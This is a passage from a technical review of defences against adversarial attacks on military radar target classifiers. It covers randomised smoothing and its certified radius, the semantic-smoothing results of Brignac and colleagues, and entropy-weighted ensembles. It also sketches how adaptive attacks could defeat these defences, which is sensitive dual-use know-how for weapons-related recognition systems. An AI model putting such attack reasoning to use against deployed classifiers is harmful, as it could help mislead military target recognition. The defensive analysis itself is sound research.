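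## Averaging over synthesised views or several models

An adversarially trained network normally classifies each image once. Some defences instead classify many altered copies of the image, or run several networks, and combine the answers. A perturbation that works on one copy or network may fail on the others. If the copies are altered with Gaussian noise, voting also gives a mathematical guarantee of robustness, which none of the radar defences described so far provides.

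### A vote with a guaranteed radius

Randomised smoothing adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, classifies the result with an ordinary network f, and repeats this many times. The most common class wins:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;P\big(f(x+n)=c\big),\qquad n\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker must move the image to change the winner. If the winning class has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up $p_B$, no change smaller than

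$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can alter the result. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes 1.28. R limits the Euclidean size of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, rather than the largest change to any pixel. Within that radius the guarantee covers every attack, including adaptive ones.

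Moving an image by δ moves its whole cloud of noisy copies by δ, and the old and new clouds overlap heavily if δ is small compared with σ. Cohen and colleagues then look for the least favourable classifier that would still produce the observed vote. It has a flat decision boundary at right angles to the movement, and its winning share falls to

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

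This stays above one half as long as the change is smaller than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, which is also the value the formula for R gives for two classes.

Suppose σ is 0.25 and the network labels 90% of the noisy copies "T72" and 10% "BMP2". The radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. Within that limit, an attacker could change one pixel by 0.32, 100 pixels by 0.032 each, or all 16,384 pixels of a chip by 0.0025 each, about 0.6/255. If the network labelled 99% of the copies "T72", the radius would be 0.58.

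Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) sets out the usual procedure. The program picks the likely winner from a first batch of noisy copies, then uses a second batch to find a lower confidence bound on $p_A$. It gives no answer if the bound is one half or less. The number of copies therefore limits the radius even when the vote is unanimous. The next table assumes 99.9% confidence.

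| Copies, all classified alike | Lower bound on $p_A$ | Largest provable radius |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.501 | 0.003σ |
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.5σ |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 2.5σ |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.8σ |

Smoothing doesn't make every classifier more robust. Cohen and colleagues show that it leaves a linear classifier's answers unchanged and recovers the true distance to its boundary. For the linear classifier from the first section, a chip with a score of 5.0 lies 3.9 from the boundary. The 8/255 attack has a Euclidean size of 4.0, just enough to cross it, which matches the earlier calculation. A deep network can gain more, because the vote averages out small regions of wrong answers near an image.

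### How large a radius radar would need

Converting the attacks described earlier to Euclidean size shows how demanding a useful guarantee would be.

| Change | Euclidean size |
|---|---|
| 0.001 in every pixel of an MSTAR chip | 0.13 |
| 8/255 in every cell of a 128-cell range profile | 0.36 |
| 0.005 in every pixel of a chip | 0.64 |
| Three simulated scatterers of typical strength | 3.6 |
| 8/255 in every pixel of a chip | 4.0 |
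| New speckle on a chip full of grass | 19 |

On ImageNet photographs, the accuracy Cohen and colleagues could certify fell quickly as the radius grew, from 49% at 0.5 to 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. The networks' ordinary accuracy also fell, from 67% to 57% and then 44%, because certifying a larger radius requires more noise. These figures don't predict results on MSTAR, which has far fewer classes.

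The network whose predictions are counted in the vote has to classify noisy images well, which usually means training it on them. Adversarial training can also help. According to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), combining it with Gaussian smoothing produced the best certified Euclidean radii at the time. The overview also cites several negative results that point to an unavoidable trade-off between accuracy and robustness in smoothed models.

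### Replacing noise with new views

Brignac, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification*, object that adding Gaussian noise to an image doesn't produce one that a radar would record. Their method still classifies by vote, but it replaces the noisy copies with synthetic images of the same vehicle from other directions.

The generator receives the chip and the angles from which the radar recorded it. A network turns the chip into a three-dimensional grid of features that roughly represents the scene. The program picks a new azimuth and elevation at random from those in the training data, traces rays through the grid from that direction, and combines the features along each ray into a coarse feature image. A diffusion model, which creates images by removing noise step by step, then produces a radar image that fits the feature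 image and the chosen angles. The classifier labels each generated view, and the most common label becomes the final prediction.

Brignac and colleagues expect the generator to drop an adversarial pattern because it doesn't fit what the generator has learned about vehicles. This is plausible for faint pixel changes but less clear for an added reflector. A real reflector is part of the scene, so an accurate generator should show it from every angle at which the radar could see it. The defence would then work against the reflector only where the generator reproduces the scene inaccurately.

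The method also loses the guarantee, because the proof for Gaussian noise requires the noisy copies to move exactly as far as the image does, and a small change to a chip could change the generated views by any amount. A working system might also have to estimate the aspect angle before generating any views, since the radar's position is known but the direction an unknown vehicle is facing is not.

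### The MSTAR test

Brignac and colleagues describe their test set as 500 MSTAR chips, 50 chosen at random from each of ten classes. They compare semantic smoothing with noise smoothing that uses 100 copies per chip. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Attack | Undefended | Noise, σ = 0.002 | Noise, σ = 0.02 | One view | Ten views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.00 | 99.45 | 20.00 | 85.09 | 94.72 |
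| PGD, ε = 0.001 | 44.04 | 59.63 | 20.36 | 82.90 | 95.45 |
| PGD, ε = 0.002 | 7.07 | 11.45 | 20.91 | 84.72 | 94.18 |
| PGD, ε = 0.005 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 20.55 | 82.36 | 94.18 |
| One On-Target scatterer | 59.19 | 62.91 | 17.36 | 82.45 | 90.90 |
| Two On-Target scatterers | 33.54 | 33.82 | 16.55 | 80.18 | 88.00 |
| Three On-Target scatterers | 30.51 | 27.64 | 16.18 | 75.27 | 85.63 |
| One SMGAA scatterer | 53.94 | 60.27 | 17.82 | 81.45 | 91.63 |

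The largest PGD budget, 0.005, is about 1.3/255, a sixth of the usual 8/255. It still reduces the undefended network's accuracy to zero, while averaging over ten generated views keeps accuracy at 94.18%. With this defence, accuracy falls further under the scatterer attacks, by 9 points with three On-Target scatterers, so the generator apparently reproduces some of the false reflectors in the new views.

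The percentages fit a total of 550 chips rather than 500, but the undefended network's accuracies under attack fit 495, which is 90% of 550. Brignac and colleagues probably attacked only the chips that the network had classified correctly and measured the undefended network's accuracy on those. Over all 550 chips, its accuracy against three On-Target scatterers would be 27.5%, so the smaller denominator makes the defence look slightly less effective than it was.

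They also report that semantic smoothing improves clean accuracy. It does so by 4.7 points with ten views, but the starting accuracy of 90% is poor for MSTAR, where modern networks exceed 99%.

### Attacks that stop at the classifier

With ten views, accuracy under PGD stays within a percentage point of clean accuracy at all three budgets. A nearly flat curve wouldn't prove much by itself at such small budgets, but the reason for this one is fairly clear. Brignac and colleagues computed every attack on the classifier alone, then passed the altered chip to the generator. As in the earlier tests with transferred examples, the attacks were designed for a different system from the one tested.

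They leave fully informed attacks to future work. Such an attack would average its gradients over many generated views, as the attack on random resizing did over many random sizes. Computing gradients through all the diffusion steps would take a lot of computation, but an attacker may not need them. Every view starts from the same grid of features, so the attacker could look for a small change that makes the grid for a T72 resemble the grid for a BMP2. This search would need only the first network in the generator, which has no random steps to average over.

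A single generated view gives the right answer for 85.09% of clean chips. If the errors in different views were independent, a vote over ten views would be correct at least 99% of the time, but the measured figure is 94.72%. The generator seems to make errors on some chips that affect most of their views. An attacker would try to cause such errors on purpose, and the voting results suggest that this might work.

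The results so far show that semantic smoothing stops many attacks by an opponent who knows the classifier but not the defence. They do not establish its robust accuracy against an opponent who knows both.

### Which images trained the generator?

Brignac and colleagues don't say which images they used to train the generator or the classifier, so the test chips may have been among them. If they were, the generator could have learned the clean versions of those chips and restored them. Even a random split would leave most test chips with a near-duplicate in the training set.

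Generators trained on few radar images are prone to this kind of memorisation. *SAR-DisentDM*, by Yang, Tang and colleagues, reports that they suffer from "severe azimuth overfitting", meaning that they learn the particular angles in the training set instead of how a vehicle's image changes between them. *SAR-NeRF* (2023), which presents another method of generating views, describes a clearer test, with 24 MSTAR images spaced 15° apart used for training and the other 275 for testing.

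The generator may also fail on unfamiliar vehicles. If it has learned only ten types, it might redraw an eleventh as one of the ten, and the votes would then agree on a wrong answer. A good first test would be a T72 whose serial number is missing from the training data.

### A weak baseline

Brignac and colleagues conclude that semantic smoothing outperforms noise smoothing, but they don't mention training their classifier on noisy images, and its results suggest that they didn't. Voting over noisy copies doesn't help if the classifier gets most of them wrong. Without an attack, accuracy falls to 28.91% at σ = 0.01 and 20.00% at σ = 0.02, even though the larger value is only 5/255, about a fifth of the natural variation of speckle on grass.

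None of the noise levels could have given a useful guarantee either. With σ = 0.002 and 100 unanimous votes, the provable radius is 0.003, while the weakest PGD attack in the test can be as large as 0.13. Covering that attack would require a σ of at least 0.085, over four times the highest level tested.

Some of the baseline figures are also puzzling. Adding noise with σ = 0.002, half a grey level in an 8-bit image, appears to raise clean accuracy from 90.00% to 99.45%. Such a small change should hardly affect a network, so the two columns may come from different classifiers. Under the weakest PGD attack, accuracy is 45.09% with one, five or ten noisy copies, but 59.63% with 100.

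A fair baseline would retrain the classifier on noisy chips at each value of σ. For designers who can't retrain it, Microsoft describes using a custom-trained denoiser to clean each noisy copy before the existing classifier labels it. The vote still has a certified radius because the guarantee applies to any classifier, and the denoiser and existing classifier together count as one.

### The price of a generated view

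Semantic smoothing requires generating and classifying a separate view for each of its N votes. Brignac and colleagues give the computation only as a formula. For a different SAR generator, *GeoDiff-SAR* (2026) reports about 13 seconds per image on a powerful desktop graphics card. At that speed, generating ten views per chip would take over two minutes for one chip and about three and a half days for the standard MSTAR test set. By comparison, the compressed network in *ARMOR* classifies a chip in a few milliseconds on a small board. A faster generator would narrow the gap, but for now the method looks better suited to checking a few important targets than to searching large areas.

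### Several networks instead of several views

An ensemble puts the same image through different networks. Oveis, Ahuja and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy-Based Bayesian Model Averaging for Enhancing Classification Resilience Against Adversarial Perturbations*, combine four networks that others had trained on photographs: MobileNet, VGG16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. They fine-tune each one on clean MSTAR chips and give more weight to whichever is more certain about the chip at hand. If network k gives class i the probability $p_{ki}$, its entropy and weight are

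$$H_k=-\sum_i p_{ki}\ln p_{ki},\qquad w_k=\frac{e^{-H_k}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j}}$$

Entropy is zero when a network puts all its probability on one class and ln 10 when it spreads the probability evenly over ten classes. A fully certain network therefore gets ten times the weight of a fully undecided one.

For the test, Oveis and colleagues trained a fifth, simpler network and computed FGSM examples on it. At ε = 0.02, about 5/255, that network's accuracy fell from 97% to 46%. It still classified 78% of the chips in one class correctly, but only 9% in another. The four other networks were more accurate on the same examples, and the weighted average was the most accurate.

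Oveis and colleagues explain that the fifth network suffered most because they had designed the attack for it. But that network isn't part of the ensemble, so they didn't attack the defended system directly. The test shows that one-step examples from a simple network transfer only partly to four larger ones, and that averaging helps against whatever does transfer. An attacker with access to the ensemble could compute the gradient through all four networks and the weighting formula.

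The weighting could even help the attacker. Suppose an attack makes one network give a wrong class 99% probability, while each of the other three gives the true class 60% and spreads the rest evenly. The misled network has much lower entropy, so it receives 59% of the total weight. The wrong class then wins with a probability of about 60%, against 24% for the true one. With equal weights, the true class would have won by 45% to 28%. Such confident errors are realistic, since three scatterers made the undefended network of Peng and colleagues assign the wrong class an average confidence of 91%.

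Still, averaging can make a system harder to attack, even when the attacker has full access. For example, suppose four linear classifiers like the one in the first section all give a chip a score of 5.0, but the signs of their weights are independent. Many of the weights cancel in the average, and the worst shift an attacker can cause falls from 5.1 to about 1.9. If the four had identical weights, averaging would not help. Real networks trained on the same chips probably fall between these cases, and a white-box attack on the whole ensemble would show how much robustness averaging adds.

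Members of the same group also presented *Efficient Ensemble Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense in SAR-ATR* at the 2025 European Radar Conference. Pruning an ensemble normally removes networks that contribute little, which saves computation but leaves an attacker fewer networks to fool.

### Certified robustness for radar

As of October 2026, no one seems to have published a certified robustness result for a SAR or range-profile classifier. Arun, Soni and Raj (2026), in *Towards Adversarial Robustness of SAR ATR via GANs and Deep Learning*, treat certified defences as still to be developed. They mention randomised smoothing adapted to speckle but give no certified accuracy for it.

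*Machine Learning Enhanced Laser Spectroscopy for Multi-Species Gas Detection* (2026) applies the method beyond photographs, to a laser-based gas sensor. On MSTAR, using 1,000 noisy copies of each test chip would take 2.4 million classifications, a fifth of what Square Attack might need.

Even if the network classifies all 100,000 noisy copies of a chip the same way, guaranteeing the result against a change of 8/255 in every pixel would require noise with σ of about 1.05. Noise that strong is as large as the brightest reflector in a chip scaled from 0 to 1, and a network would probably recognise little through it. A guarantee against smaller changes is more realistic. At σ = 0.25, the same number of unanimous copies could cover changes of up to 1.9/255 per pixel, more than the largest PGD budget that Brignac and colleagues tested.

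The perturbation from three scatterers is nearly as large in Euclidean norm as the full pixel attack, so ordinary smoothing is no better suited to it. *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (2022) cites methods that randomise the parameters of an image transformation instead of the pixels. These methods are hard to apply to an added reflector because the original chip has no such reflector whose parameters could be randomised. For a single scatterer, the nearly exhaustive search discussed earlier may be the closest practical substitute for a proof of robustness.

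Formal verification, which analyses the network itself instead of sampling its outputs, looks more promising for range profiles than for SAR images because range profiles have so few inputs. *The RFML Ecosystem* (2020), a survey of machine learning for radio signals, reported that formal verification had not scaled to the leading deep networks. Cohen and colleagues put the limit for exact methods at around 100,000 activations, the intermediate values that a network computes, and note that even those networks needed special training that limited what they could learn. A layer with 32 channels over 128 range cells has only about 4,000 activations.

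Smoothing is also easier on profiles, since a radius of 0.36 covers a change of 8/255 in every cell. With σ = 0.25, the network would have to give about 92% of the noisy copies the same class, but on the invented profile from the previous section, that noise has twice the energy of the target's echo. Reducing σ to 0.10 cuts the noise to a third of the echo's energy but raises the required share of copies to 99.98%.
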